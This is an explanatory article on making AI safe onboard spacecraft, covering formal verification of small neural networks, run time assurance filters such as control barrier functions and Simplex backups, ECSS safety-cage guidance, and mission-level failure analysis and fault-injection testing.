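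A detector can also locate the problem within an image. Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2026), in *Onboard-Targeted Segmentation of Straylight in Space Camera Sensors*, trained a compact network to mark pixels spoiled by stray sunlight. On simulated images of a comet mission, it found 96 percent of the spoiled pixels, and 91 percent of the pixels it marked were spoiled. Before the team trained it on space images, only 26 percent of the pixels it marked were spoiled, partly because it kept marking the Sun.

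### What happens after a warning?

The mildest response is to ignore the bad pixels or the whole image and continue navigating from a prediction. Navigation software commonly uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the target's motion from physics and corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. In the design by Gallon and colleagues, the filter skips the marked pixels. If too little of the image is usable, the spacecraft starts a camera recovery procedure, though the team has not yet worked out how to judge when an image is unusable.

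A prediction becomes less certain the longer the spacecraft goes without a measurement. The spacecraft may then need to take another exposure, look from a different angle, slow its approach or stop until it has found the target again.

The filter also improves accuracy when there is no warning. When Hadfield and colleagues tested their estimator on two image sequences in soft light, adding a Kalman filter reduced the average orientation error from 7.2° to 0.96° in one and from 2.4° to 0.75° in the other. A filter smooths out scattered errors well, but not errors that all point the same way. In direct light, Dolgov's estimator consistently placed distant targets much too close, with no sign of extra uncertainty. A filter given those estimates would tend to accept the wrong distance.

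A second sensor helps if it measures what the camera gets wrong. Church and Nikolian found that checking for implausible distances would catch only one of the large orientation errors in each kind of light, because the other wrong poses were at believable distances. A simple laser rangefinder would probably miss those other errors too. A scanning laser that records the target's shape could do better, but one that has flown on a docking mission weighs at least 12 kilograms and uses about 71 watts.

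Event cameras are a lighter option, and they cope better with extreme contrast because their pixels report changes in brightness instead of recording whole frames. *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (2025) combines an event camera with an ordinary one. But Wang, Deng and colleagues describe an event camera in which neutrons caused bursts of noise.

### What does formal verification prove?

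Tests and detectors leave open whether some small, untested change to an input would alter the answer. Formal verification can settle that question for a small network. The property is called local robustness. If f(x) is the class the network gives to input x, and δ is a change to that input, the network is locally robust at x when

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every permitted δ.

Suppose a tiny network calculates ReLU(x − 1) − 0.5 and reports a fault when the result is positive. At x = 2 the result is 0.5, so it reports a fault. If x = 2 + δ, with δ between −0.4 and 0.4, then x stays between 1.6 and 2.4. The result is then x − 1.5, which is at least 0.1. This proves that the network reports a fault for every input in that range. If δ can reach −0.6, x can be 1.4, a counterexample where the result is −0.1 and the network misses the fault.

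A solver does the same for larger networks by searching for a permitted input that changes the class, and it either finds one or proves that none exists. Each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged, so a network with 10 of them has at most 1,024 combinations. Each added ReLU doubles that number. Solvers can rule out many combinations together, but checking large networks still soon becomes impractical.

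Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, applied the Marabou solver to software that looks for unusual friction to detect faults in reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn a satellite. It relies mostly on ordinary calculations, but two neural networks each identify one type of fault and rate its urgency on a three-level scale. Each network has one hidden layer of 10 ReLU neurons. The input is a histogram of how often the friction jumps by different amounts.

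The team altered each recording in ten slightly different ways and noted the lowest and highest value in every bar of the resulting histograms. Marabou then searched all histograms between those limits for one that the network would classify differently. The team tried six kinds of change:

| Change to the recording | Result |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | The networks withstood this best of the three kinds of noise |
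| Gaussian noise | Less robust, with more potential missed faults |
| Poisson noise | Least robust, with potential missed faults in up to 100% of cases at high strength |
| Slow drift | Little effect |
| Missing data, up to 50% | Little effect on most classes |
| Scaling the whole signal | Changes above 2% often altered the urgency, but much less often hid the fault |

The networks had classified all these recordings correctly before the changes. In one case, with only 0.5 percent Gaussian noise, Marabou found a histogram that changed a fault's classification from the lowest urgency to the middle one. Developers can use counterexamples like this to find where to improve a network.

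Longuet and colleagues also proved results for whole regions of possible histograms, not just for those near one recording. For the first type of fault, they found some regions where the network always reports no fault, some where it always reports low urgency, and some where it always reports high urgency. They found no such regions for middle urgency, or for any class of the second type of fault.

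These proofs cover the two networks but not the complete fault detector. The calculations that turn a recording into a histogram were too complex for the solver, so the team estimated the histogram limits from ten samples. A real disturbance could produce a histogram outside those limits, and some histograms inside them may be physically impossible.

A pose network is much harder to verify formally. Its input is an image with many thousands of pixels, and the best one has 840 million weights. ECSS warns that formal verification can take more computing power than training. The proof also has to cover changes as large as those the real hazard causes. Glare can raise a pixel's value from 30 to 255, so a proof for changes of up to 2 would not cover it.

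Any such proof also applies only to the network as a mathematical function, with the exact weights given to the solver. If a particle later flips a bit in one of those weights, the spacecraft is running a different network, which the proof doesn't cover.

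## How does a safety envelope stop a wrong output from becoming a dangerous action?

A network can still produce a wrong output after engineers have screened its hardware, protected its calculations and tested it on realistic images. The third layer therefore checks the network's commands rather than the network itself. If a docking controller commands more speed when the spacecraft can barely stop in time, a simpler program blocks the command, whether the cause was a flipped bit, glare or poor training. This works well in simulation, but in practice it depends on accurate measurements, working thrusters and a safe alternative action.

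### How run time assurance works

Run time assurance (RTA) places a monitor between the AI and the spacecraft's thrusters. The same steps repeat in every control cycle:

1. The AI reads the spacecraft's state, such as its position and speed, and proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a simple model of the spacecraft's motion to predict where the command would lead.
3. If the spacecraft would stay inside the safety envelope, the monitor passes the command on unchanged.
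4. If not, the monitor adjusts the command or replaces it with one from a backup controller.

The monitor doesn't examine how the AI reached its command, so the same monitor can check a neural network, an ordinary program or a human pilot. Like the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, it is also simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. Engineers choose its limits by analyzing how the mission could fail.

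The envelope has to exclude states from which the spacecraft can no longer avoid a collision, as well as collisions themselves. Suppose a spacecraft that can brake at 0.01 m/s² is 50 metres from its target and closing at 1.2 m/s. It needs 72 metres to stop, so braking can no longer prevent a collision. A monitor that checks only for limits already broken would act too late. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the allowable set, which contains every state that breaks no limit now, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the spacecraft can avoid ever breaking one.

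### Switching to a backup controller

The simplest intervention is to take control away from the AI. In a design called Simplex, a decision module switches from an advanced controller to a verified backup when the advanced one proposes a dangerous command. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a ground rover whose backup controller brakes as hard as it can. From speed v, with braking a, the rover stops in a distance of v²/(2a). The backup can prevent a collision if this distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The decision module therefore checks whether the rover could still stop in time one step after following the AI's command, and switches to the backup if it could not.

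A spacecraft could use the same rule. If it coasts towards its target at 0.95 m/s and can brake at 0.01 m/s², it needs about 45 metres to stop. If the module checked once per second, it would let the spacecraft coast until it was about 46 metres away and then brake at full strength.

In traditional Simplex, the backup keeps control permanently, so one bad command could end a docking attempt. In the design by Phan and colleagues, control returns to the AI when the system is well inside the safe region, or when a simulation predicts that the AI will not trigger another switch for some time. These conditions are stricter than those for taking control away from the AI, which prevents rapid switching between the two controllers.

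### Making the smallest safe correction

A control barrier function lets the monitor correct a command gradually instead of replacing it. The function's value, h, is positive inside the safety envelope and zero at its edge. The monitor limits how fast h may fall.

Suppose a spacecraft flies straight towards its target. Let d be the remaining distance, v the speed towards the target, u the commanded acceleration towards it and a the strongest available braking. A negative u means braking. The spacecraft can stop in time if v²/(2a) is no greater than d, which is the same as saying that

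h = 2ad − v²

is not negative. The distance falls at rate v and the speed rises at rate u, so h changes at the rate

dh/dt = −2av − 2vu.

The monitor requires dh/dt ≥ −γh, where γ is a positive constant that engineers choose. This allows h to fall quickly while it is large but more and more slowly as it nears zero, so it never becomes negative. Solving for u gives the highest acceleration the monitor will allow:

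u ≤ γh/(2v) − a

With a = 0.01 m/s², d = 50 m and γ = 0.1 per second, the limits are:

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 m/s | 32 m | 0.36 | 0.0125 m/s² |
| 0.90 m/s | 40.5 m | 0.19 | 0.0006 m/s² |
| 0.95 m/s | 45.1 m | 0.0975 | −0.0049 m/s² |
| 1.00 m/s | 50 m | 0 | −0.0100 m/s² |

If the thrusters are equally strong in both directions, they can't produce more than 0.01 m/s², so the limit has no effect at 0.80 m/s. At 0.95 m/s, the spacecraft has to brake at a rate of at least about 0.005 m/s². If the AI proposes coasting, the monitor replaces the command with braking at that minimum rate. If the AI proposes braking at 0.007 m/s², the monitor leaves the command unchanged. The formula never requires more than the maximum braking, because h is never negative inside the envelope.

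A spacecraft coasting at 0.95 m/s would begin to brake gently at about 55 metres, whereas the switching rule brakes at full strength at 46 metres. The value of γ determines how early the correction starts. Doubling γ to 0.2 would let the spacecraft keep coasting at 50 metres, but it would have to brake harder later.

This example leaves out orbital dynamics. In low orbit, a spacecraft moving at 0.95 m/s relative to its target can accelerate sideways at up to about 0.002 m/s², a fifth of the available braking. Spacecraft studies usually include this effect through the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a standard approximation of the relative motion of two nearby satellites.

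A real monitor also has to enforce several limits at once. In each cycle, it solves a quadratic program to find the command closest to the AI's proposal that satisfies all of them. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) derives formulas that give the answer directly, so the monitor doesn't have to run a search many times a second.

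In *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (2026), Meinert, Stadler and colleagues apply the method to a spacecraft that catches a tumbling satellite with a robotic arm. They turned the European Space Agency's guidelines for close approaches into limits, including a cone-shaped approach corridor. Separate filters correct the spacecraft's motion, its orientation and its arm, and each later filter accounts for the commands already corrected. The spacecraft stayed safe in simulations with the satellite tumbling at various rates. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the use of control barrier functions on an F-16 fighter jet.

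### Which intervention is better?

Dunlap and colleagues' docking comparison combines the two interventions with two ways of checking safety:

| | Switch to a backup | Make the smallest correction |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope calculated before the flight | Switch if the next state would be outside the envelope | Limit how fast the safety margin shrinks |
| Safety predicted during the flight | Switch if the backup controller could no longer keep the spacecraft safe | Correct the command so that the backup controller always could |

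Calculating the envelope in advance leaves less work for the onboard computer but can be impossible for a complicated spacecraft. Predicting the backup's path avoids this problem but takes more computing time. The prediction also covers only a limited period and doesn't guarantee safety after that.

Switching to a backup is simple, and engineers can design the backup to suit human operators. Corrections are smoother and let the AI continue its task, but they create a system that engineers may not have analysed, because the spacecraft then responds partly to the AI and partly to the filter. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) demonstrates this with an aircraft's pitch control. The filter kept the aircraft within its limits, but while active, it invalidated the original controller's robustness margins, which describe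 how much delay or modelling error a controller can tolerate before it becomes unstable.

A spacecraft can use both a filter and a backup controller, in stages. Dunlap and colleagues describe four plans. Plan A is the AI controller, and Plan B is a filter that frequently steps in and out. Under Plan C, a backup takes over and stays in control until some condition is met, such as operators finishing their investigation of a fault. Plan D is an emergency response to prevent the loss of the spacecraft.

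### Safety cages in European guidance

ECSS describes a similar architecture, the safety cage, as a set of rules that block every path to a catastrophic state. Each rule pairs a condition with an intervention. The intervention can be an inhibition, which prevents a change, such as stopping a command that would over-pressurise a propellant pipe, or an action, which forces a change, such as starting an avoidance manoeuvre. Simplex and control barrier functions would fit this description, but a cage may also include a check for unfamiliar inputs, a vote between algorithms, an electrical cut-off switch or a human with a veto.

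A cage can therefore check an estimate before the spacecraft acts on it. In the handbook's rendezvous example, a network estimates the distance to another spacecraft from images, and a Kalman filter calculates the range in which the estimate should lie. An estimate outside that range raises an alarm. The spacecraft can then navigate by its other sensors or move away.

In another example, a network estimates a lunar lander's height to decide when to fire the engine. Firing too late causes a crash, while firing too early mostly wastes fuel. ECSS suggests running a conventional height calculation alongside the network and comparing their results. The network is more precise, but a referee program can give the conventional method priority as the lander nears the ground.

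The ECSS handbook advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", because a second network could add failures of its own. This conflicts with Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal that an intermediate guard may use AI if something simpler guards it. The handbook's advice is easier to follow when the hazard can be measured as a single number, such as a pressure, than when the safety cage has to interpret a scene.

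### How well has it worked in spacecraft studies?

Much of the evidence comes from Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space, a three-year programme of the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that steer one satellite around another to inspect it. The networks learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and receives a numerical reward for good results.

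The programme's limits cover collisions, speed, distance, temperature, battery charge, rotation, fuel and pointing cameras at the Sun. Control barrier functions enforce most of them, and a switching monitor enforces those that barrier functions don't suit, such as total fuel use. Operators can rank the limits, change their values, turn them off or override the AI with their own commands. This helps when a mission changes, but an operator's mistake could weaken the envelope. The team has not yet tested how well operators use the interface, leaving that to future work.

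The clearest figures come from Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*. They simulated a 12-kilogram satellite that could move and turn in every direction, and trained ten networks with a filter and ten without. Each then flew the same 100 test cases in the set-up it had trained in:

| Result | Without the filter | With the filter |
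|---|---|---|
| Time steps that broke any limit | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Broke the speed limit, which tightens near the target | 4.2% | 0.001% |
| Broke the rule on avoiding a collision | 0.14% | 0% |
| Would have come too close with the thrusters off | 0.99% | 0% |
| Fuel use, measured as total change in speed | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |
| Time to complete the inspection | 3,031 s | 3,264 s |

Both groups of networks completed the inspection, but those with the filter used 46 percent more fuel. As in the braking example above, a satellite breaks the collision rule as soon as it may no longer be able to stop in time, so breaking the rule didn't necessarily mean hitting the target.

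The violations that remained with the filter happened when limits conflicted. Dunlap and colleagues let the filter slightly relax any limit except the collision rule. The filter ran once a second, although the network issued a new command only every ten seconds. The mathematics assumes continuous checking, so a filter that acts only every ten seconds can fail to keep the satellite safe.

These figures don't show what happens when engineers add a filter to a finished network, because the two groups trained differently. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues tested this in one simulated flight. The filter often slowed the satellite, which saved 10 m/s of fuel, but the satellite no longer inspected every point.

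Training with a filter can also teach the AI to depend on it, which is a problem because the filter may fail. Hobbs and colleagues report that networks learned to let the filter handle risky situations unless each intervention reduced their reward. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum in two ways. Some networks learned from a backup's replacement for each dangerous command, while others received a penalty for the command. When tested without the backup from 1,000 starting positions, the networks trained on replacements issued a dangerous command every time, and those trained with penalties never did. ECSS likewise suggests penalising outputs during training when they come close to the cage's limits.

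### What happened with real measurements?

In the simulations, the filter received the satellite's exact position and speed. For a laboratory demonstration, Dunlap and colleagues replaced the satellite with a drone, and one metre in the room represented 65 metres in space. They used an ordinary controller to steer the drone towards a collision and set the filter to keep it the equivalent of 10 metres from the target.

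The filter first used simulated positions while the drone copied the simulated path. The simulated satellite stopped at 10 metres, but the drone strayed slightly over the boundary. The filter did not have the drone's actual position, so it could not correct this.

The team then gave the filter the drone's measured position and speed, which contained noise. This time both the simulated satellite and the drone crossed the boundary, so the guarantee that the satellite would never cross it no longer held. The filter still prevented most of the danger, because both settled close to the boundary instead of continuing to the target.

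Noise also pushed the inspection network off its usual path and towards the laboratory wall. A separate safety filter, which the laboratory uses to protect its drones, intervened.

### Can a space computer run the filter fast enough?

The AFRL team estimates that the inspection system needs at most ten commands a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, timed three kinds of filter on one radiation-tolerant processor and three commercial ones. The typical times are averages of the middle half of the measurements for each set-up:

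| Filter | Radiation-tolerant: typical | Radiation-tolerant: longest | Commercial: typical | Commercial: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope calculated in advance | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms | 2.8 to 6.9 ms | 148 ms |
| Backup path predicted in flight | 0.5 to 5.6 ms | 9.2 ms | 5.6 to 35 ms | 543 ms |
| Version for infrequent checks | 3.9 to 15 ms | Stopped at 60,000 ms | 14 to 36 ms | 579 ms |

The radiation-tolerant processor ran faster software, written in C++ instead of Python, so the table does not compare the chips fairly. The network itself took at most about 5 milliseconds on any chip.

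The longest times for the first two filters exceed 100 milliseconds on the commercial processors, so Dunlap and colleagues are too optimistic when they conclude that both are fast enough on every processor. Hobbs and colleagues are also too optimistic when they state that most filters stay well below 2 milliseconds on both types of processor. An occasional delay of 148 milliseconds would probably do little harm, since a spacecraft moving at 0.95 m/s travels only 14 centimetres in that time. But in 60 seconds it would travel 57 metres, farther than the whole distance in the braking example. A filter that searches for an answer therefore needs a time limit and a safe command to use if the time runs out.

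### What does the guarantee depend on?

The mathematical guarantee depends on knowing the spacecraft's position and speed. In the braking example, suppose the target is 50 metres away but the camera system reports 60. At 1.05 m/s, the spacecraft needs 55 metres to stop, so braking can't prevent a collision. But the monitor calculates h from the reported 60 metres, gets a positive number and treats the spacecraft as safe.

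The usual solution is to add a margin for sensor error. If the distance could be wrong by 10 metres and the speed by 0.05 m/s, the monitor can subtract 10 metres from the reported distance and add 0.05 m/s to the reported speed. At a reported 50 metres, this lowers the highest permitted speed from 1 m/s to about 0.84 m/s.

van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, note that most work on these filters assumes the true state is always known. Their own method predicts the path from the estimated state and surrounds it with an envelope of possible errors. If the whole envelope stays safe, so does the spacecraft, and the method ensures that the thrusters can always carry out some safe command. However, the proof requires a known limit on measurement error and an exact model of the spacecraft's motion. Related work by the same researchers allows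 for errors in the model but assumes the state is known exactly.

A limit on measurement error is hard to justify when a neural network interprets camera images, because Dolgov's calculated margins failed badly in direct light. A separate distance sensor is a firmer basis for the monitor than a wider margin around the same camera's estimate.

The monitor also relies on the thrusters. If a fault halves the braking force, a spacecraft moving at 0.80 m/s needs 64 metres to stop instead of 32. The monitor in the example would still not act at 50 metres, because it assumes full braking force. Engineers can plan for half the braking force from the start, but the approach then takes longer because the highest safe speed at 50 metres is about 0.71 m/s.

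Even when the thrusters work, there may be no command that satisfies every limit. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give tests for systems with linear equations of motion that identify regions where a safe command always exists. A controller that plans ahead can also avoid many conflicts between limits. In *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026), the planning controller provides the main protection, and a control barrier function is an optional extra check just before commands reach the thrusters.

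Radiation can also disturb the computer that runs the monitor. A flipped bit could change the monitor's value for the braking limit, or the monitor could freeze and stop checking. For critical uses, ECSS advises that the AI and the safety cage share as little power supply, memory and data wiring as possible. This keeps one fault from disabling both, although they may still share a sensor.

The timing results suggest that running the monitor on a separate computer is practical. The fastest filter took at most 0.42 milliseconds on a processor running at up to 3,600 MHz. On a radiation-hardened 200 MHz processor like the one in the Perseverance rover, it would take about 8 milliseconds if the time depended only on clock speed. This estimate is crude, and the AFRL team did not test a radiation-hardened processor. Still, a small monitor could probably run on hardware that is far too slow for a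 large neural network.

### When is it dangerous to stop?

Many satellites have a basic form of run time assurance called safe mode. After a fault, the satellite stops its normal work, points its solar panels at the Sun and tries to contact the ground. This suits a satellite that is alone in its orbit, because it can usually wait for instructions. Near another spacecraft, waiting may cause a collision. A satellite that enters safe mode 50 metres from its target while closing at 0.5 m/s will reach the target in under two minutes unless it brakes.

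Braking to a halt may not keep a satellite safe. Suppose it stops 50 metres to one side of its target, at right angles to the plane of the target's orbit, and turns off its thrusters. The two orbits are now slightly tilted relative to each other, so they cross. By the equations in Dunlap and colleagues' inspection study, the satellite drifts back and comes within 15 metres of the target, the study's threshold for a collision, after about 20 minutes. The study's filter would have accepted this position, because its check that the satellite would stay clear with its thrusters off covered only the next 500 seconds.

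Engineers can prepare an escape route instead. One option is a parking orbit, an elliptical path that carries the satellite around its target about once per orbit without using fuel. Dunlap and colleagues' docking comparison uses such paths for its backup. A typical loop might extend 100 metres above and below the target and 200 metres ahead of and behind it. In the idealised equations, the satellite stays on this loop forever, but a speed error of 1 centimetre per second along the orbit shifts the loop by about 180 metres each time round. The satellite therefore needs accurate measurements to enter a parking orbit and occasional corrections to stay there.

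Switching controllers brings its own risk. ECSS warns that a spacecraft may pass through other unsafe states on its way from a dangerous state to a safe one. A satellite that turns away from its target to escape might point its camera at the Sun or swing a solar panel into the target. Engineers therefore have to check the whole escape manoeuvre for each stage of the approach.

A lander has fewer options. If its engine stops 100 metres above the Moon, it will hit the ground about 11 seconds later at 18 m/s or more. Early in the descent, the lander may be able to climb away, but only if it has enough fuel and thrust. Below some height, the only safe backup is a simpler controller that can finish the landing using sensors that still work if the AI's fail.

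## How is a whole mission with AI on board verified?

Chips, networks and safety monitors can each pass their own tests and still fail as a system. Hodson, Loveless and colleagues (2024) warn in *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems*, a NASA guide, that combining failure-tolerant parts does not by itself make the whole system failure-tolerant. The fourth layer, mission verification, therefore starts from what the mission must achieve, tests the parts together and continues after launch.

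In a made-up mission, a spacecraft approaches an uncrewed satellite that sends no signals to help it. The spacecraft has to fly from 100 metres away to a hold point 40 metres from the satellite, and must never come within 20 metres. A neural network estimates the satellite's distance and orientation from camera images, and ordinary software uses these estimates to steer. A laser rangefinder also measures the distance, and a safety monitor runs on a separate computer.

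### From hazards to requirements

Engineers assess the consequences of failure before they choose a design. In a functional failure modes and effects analysis, they list every function and consider at least two ways it can fail. It can stop (a loss), or it can do the wrong thing or act at the wrong time (a malfunction). For each failure, they record the worst effect and the time to effect, which is how long the failure takes to do harm. In an example from Hodson and colleagues, a malfunction of attitude control during docking causes a collision in less than a minute.

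This analysis ignores probability, so nobody can dismiss a dangerous failure early on as unlikely. It also covers combinations of failures, because two that are harmless separately can be disastrous together. For example, real systems have nearly been lost when navigation and communication failed at the same time.

The worst effect a software failure could have determines the software's criticality category. Like the docking controller described earlier, the pose network would be in category A without a safeguard. The monitor lowers the network to category B, but the monitor itself has to meet the requirements for category A.

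The next step is to divide the mission requirement among the parts. ECSS recommends deriving acceptable performance from the mission's needs, not just from how well the model does on its data. For the approach, the division could look like this:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Pose network | One distance estimate per second, wrong by at most 2 metres |
| Rangefinder | One reading per second, wrong by at most 1 metre |
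| Monitor | Raise an alarm if the two differ by more than 3 metres three times in a row |
| Thrusters | Start braking within 2 seconds of an alarm, at 0.01 m/s² |
| Operators | Approve each approach before it begins |

If the network and the rangefinder both meet their requirements, their distance estimates never differ by more than 3 metres, so the monitor raises no false alarms.

### Which parts can fail together?

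The monitor is useless if the same fault disables both it and the network. Hodson and colleagues therefore ask designers to divide the electronics into fault containment regions. A region is a group of components that one fault could affect, for example because they share a power supply. If a system has to survive one failure, functions whose combined failure would be catastrophic must be spread over at least two regions. The camera and the AI computer could form one region, and the rangefinder and the monitor another.

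Designers also write down a failure hypothesis, which states how many failures the system must survive and of what kinds. A failed component may send nothing, send data late, send wrong data that looks valid, or send different data to different recipients. Assuming that a failed AI computer goes silent would be unsafe, because the Zynq board in the proton test described earlier kept sending wrong answers on time. Designers who leave out a kind of failure must show that its consequences are minor or that the overall risk is acceptably low.

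A system required to survive one hardware failure must still cope with ordinary radiation upsets afterwards. If the rangefinder breaks, a single bit flip in the AI computer could leave the spacecraft with no correct distance. The simplest rule for the example mission is to abandon the approach as soon as the rangefinder fails.

The NASA guide deals mainly with physical faults, not design defects, so the separate regions it describes give little protection against a network's wrong outputs. It lists shared software, though, as a source of common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several regions.

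### One failure, worked through

Suppose the distance estimate sticks when the spacecraft is 60 metres from the target and closing at 0.5 m/s. The number is wrong but plausible. The entry in the detailed failure analysis could read:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The network keeps reporting a distance of about 60 metres |
| Possible causes | Corrupted memory or accelerator, or software that keeps supplying an old image |
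| Immediate effect | The navigation software concludes that the spacecraft has stopped |
| Effect on the mission | The spacecraft accelerates towards the target, which can lead to a collision |
| Detection | The monitor compares the estimate with the rangefinder |
| Response | The monitor takes control, brakes and flies a prepared escape route |
| Test | Make the estimate stick in trials with the real computers, and time the response |

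The engineers have to show that the response comes in time. In the worst case, the spacecraft accelerates toward the target at 0.01 m/s², the most its thrusters can produce in either direction. After t seconds, its distance from the target is 60 − 0.5t − 0.005t² metres, and its speed is 0.5 + 0.01t metres per second. It can still stop outside 20 metres if its stopping distance, 50 × (0.5 + 0.01t)² metres, is no more than the remaining distance minus 20. That holds until about 22 seconds after the estimate sticks.

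Measurement errors delay the alarm. If the network was reading 2 metres short and the rangefinder reads 1 metre long, the spacecraft has to travel 6 metres before the two readings differ by more than 3 metres, which takes about 11 seconds. The monitor records its third bad reading at 13 seconds, and the thrusters start braking at 15 seconds. The spacecraft comes to rest about 30 metres from the target.

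The same response would be too late if the estimate stuck at 45 metres while the spacecraft was still closing at 0.5 m/s, because the spacecraft would have only 11 seconds. The failure analysis therefore adds a requirement for the steering software, which must slow the spacecraft to about 0.38 m/s before it gets that close.

Other checks might miss this failure. A watchdog timer would not trigger because the program is still running normally, and a range check would pass because 60 metres is a reasonable distance. Even the Kalman filter check that ECSS suggests for a rendezvous could fail. If the filter keeps accepting the stuck value, its estimate of the spacecraft's speed may gradually fall to zero, which would keep its limits around 60 metres. A stuck orientation would need its own entry, because a rangefinder cannot detect it.

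### Testing the network and its flight version

Engineers test the network alone before they test it with the rest of the spacecraft. ECSS recommends separate tests on important groups of inputs, such as images taken in poor light, because a good average score across all inputs can hide failures in one group.

Developers also have to keep the test data separate from the training data. Consecutive frames from one approach are nearly identical, so if developers split shuffled frames between the two sets, the test will partly measure memorization. They should assign each whole approach to one set or the other.

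Developers usually compress a model before flight so that it runs faster and uses less memory, but compression can change its answers. Wang and colleagues' review of space robotics describes a study that converted a pose network to low-precision numbers for Akida, a low-power AI chip. On 35,889 synthetic test inputs, the average error score rose from 0.036 to 0.101, and the number of rejected poses rose from 1 to 162. ECSS advises developers to repeat the accuracy and robustness tests after compression. It also lists tools that search for inputs on which the original and compressed versions disagree, which could reveal rare errors that an average hides.

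Tests on the flight processor then measure speed, memory use and power. Speed includes both the number of answers per second and the age of each estimate when the spacecraft acts on it. Wang and colleagues describe a robot-control network whose output rose from 15.9 to 108.8 commands a second when it produced eight commands at a time. But each calculation took longer, and the robot carried out all eight commands before it used a new image.

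Overheating can slow the network until the controller is acting on old images, so Wang and colleagues recommend running a realistic workload in a thermal vacuum chamber, with the processor mounted and cooled as it will be in flight.

### Simulations with deliberate faults

The next step is to close the loop, so that the network's estimates affect the spacecraft's motion and the motion affects the next image. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, 2026), a review of 203 papers, stresses that a network's properties differ from those of the spacecraft it helps to control. A small distance error on one image may be harmless, or the steering software may amplify it over the next minute.

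Monte Carlo simulation repeats the approach thousands of times with randomly varied lighting, starting positions, sensor errors and thruster strengths. *Explainable AI-Enhanced Supervisory Control for High-Precision Spacecraft Formation* (2025) combines such simulations with mathematical stability arguments. The AI in that design chooses only the controller's settings and the length of one phase of the manoeuvre, so it can cause fewer kinds of failure than a network that steers directly.

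Engineers can also inject faults, which makes rare failures practical to test. Suppose an estimate sticks in one approach out of 1,000. Random simulation would need about 3 million approaches to produce 3,000 stuck estimates, but engineers need only 3,000 runs if they inject the fault into every one. If none of those runs has a violation, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 stuck estimates cause a violation. The risk of a violation from this fault is then less than about one in a million approaches, provided the assumed fault rate and the simulator are right.

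The test runs have to cover different distances and speeds and include measurement errors that delay the alarm. Engineers should also create the fault in several ways, such as freezing the camera feed or corrupting the accelerator. If they only replace the final number, they will not find out whether a real fault also disturbs the monitor.

### From simulation to real hardware

Hardware-in-the-loop tests replace parts of the simulation with real equipment. Each kind of test makes some things real and leaves others artificial:

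| Test | What is real | What remains artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Processor in the loop | The chip, its timing and its number format | The spacecraft and its surroundings |
| Optical bench | The camera and its images | The spacecraft's motion |
| Robotic arms | Sensors, relative motion and physical contact | Motion calculated from a model, in a limited space |
| Air-bearing table | Nearly frictionless motion in a plane | Motion in the other directions, and the weight and drag of the supports |

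Wang and colleagues describe a test in which a control network ran on Loihi 2, a chip that imitates some features of nerve cells, and steered a simulated Astrobee robot. The network used less energy than the original version did on a graphics processor, but the robot finished farther from its intended position and orientation. A test that measured only energy would have missed this loss of accuracy.

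Simulators share their designers' blind spots, which is a serious objection to all of these tests. If the same team misunderstands how sunlight reflects off the target, the mistake can enter the training images, the test images and the laboratory's lamp settings. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about misunderstood physics applies here too. *Enabling Robust, Real-Time Verification of Vision-Based Navigation through View Synthesis* notes that testing on location before a mission is impossible and results from earlier image collections do not transfer reliably.

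A separate team can build a second simulator, and engineers can check both against laboratory measurements. Wang and colleagues also recommend leaving the network unchanged when it first moves from simulation to hardware, so that engineers can see differences between the two before retraining hides them. For example, a network adapted to an air-bearing table may learn to compensate for the table.

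These precautions cannot reveal a hazard that nobody has thought of, so the objection is strongest against claims of extremely low failure rates. Simulation is still worth doing because it is the cheapest way to find a monitor that reacts too slowly. The objection does support giving the monitor its own distance sensor, so that safety does not depend entirely on how well the team imagined the target's appearance.

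### Prove the network correct, or protect the spacecraft from it?

The European handbook ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, published in November 2024, offers guidance and leaves each project to define its own standards for AI. For system testing, it recommends treating the machine-learning part as a black box and concentrating on how it interacts with everything around it. It calls for at least a failure modes and effects analysis, covering each module's failures and their effects on the whole system. Teams should then consider protections against any failure that could cause a catastrophe or the loss of the mission. They should also use unfamiliar inputs to test whether the backup systems respond properly.

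The handbook describes two ways to deal with a dangerous failure. Formal verification can prove that a network never produces certain outputs, in which case the spacecraft may need no extra monitoring equipment. A safety cage lets designers avoid many of the difficulties of verifying a network, but a cage that is too tight makes the AI less useful, and one that is too loose lets errors through. ECSS advises teams to consider both, since neither is always simpler. It also expects that, as methods improve, some AI functions will eventually rely on formal verification alone, without a cage.

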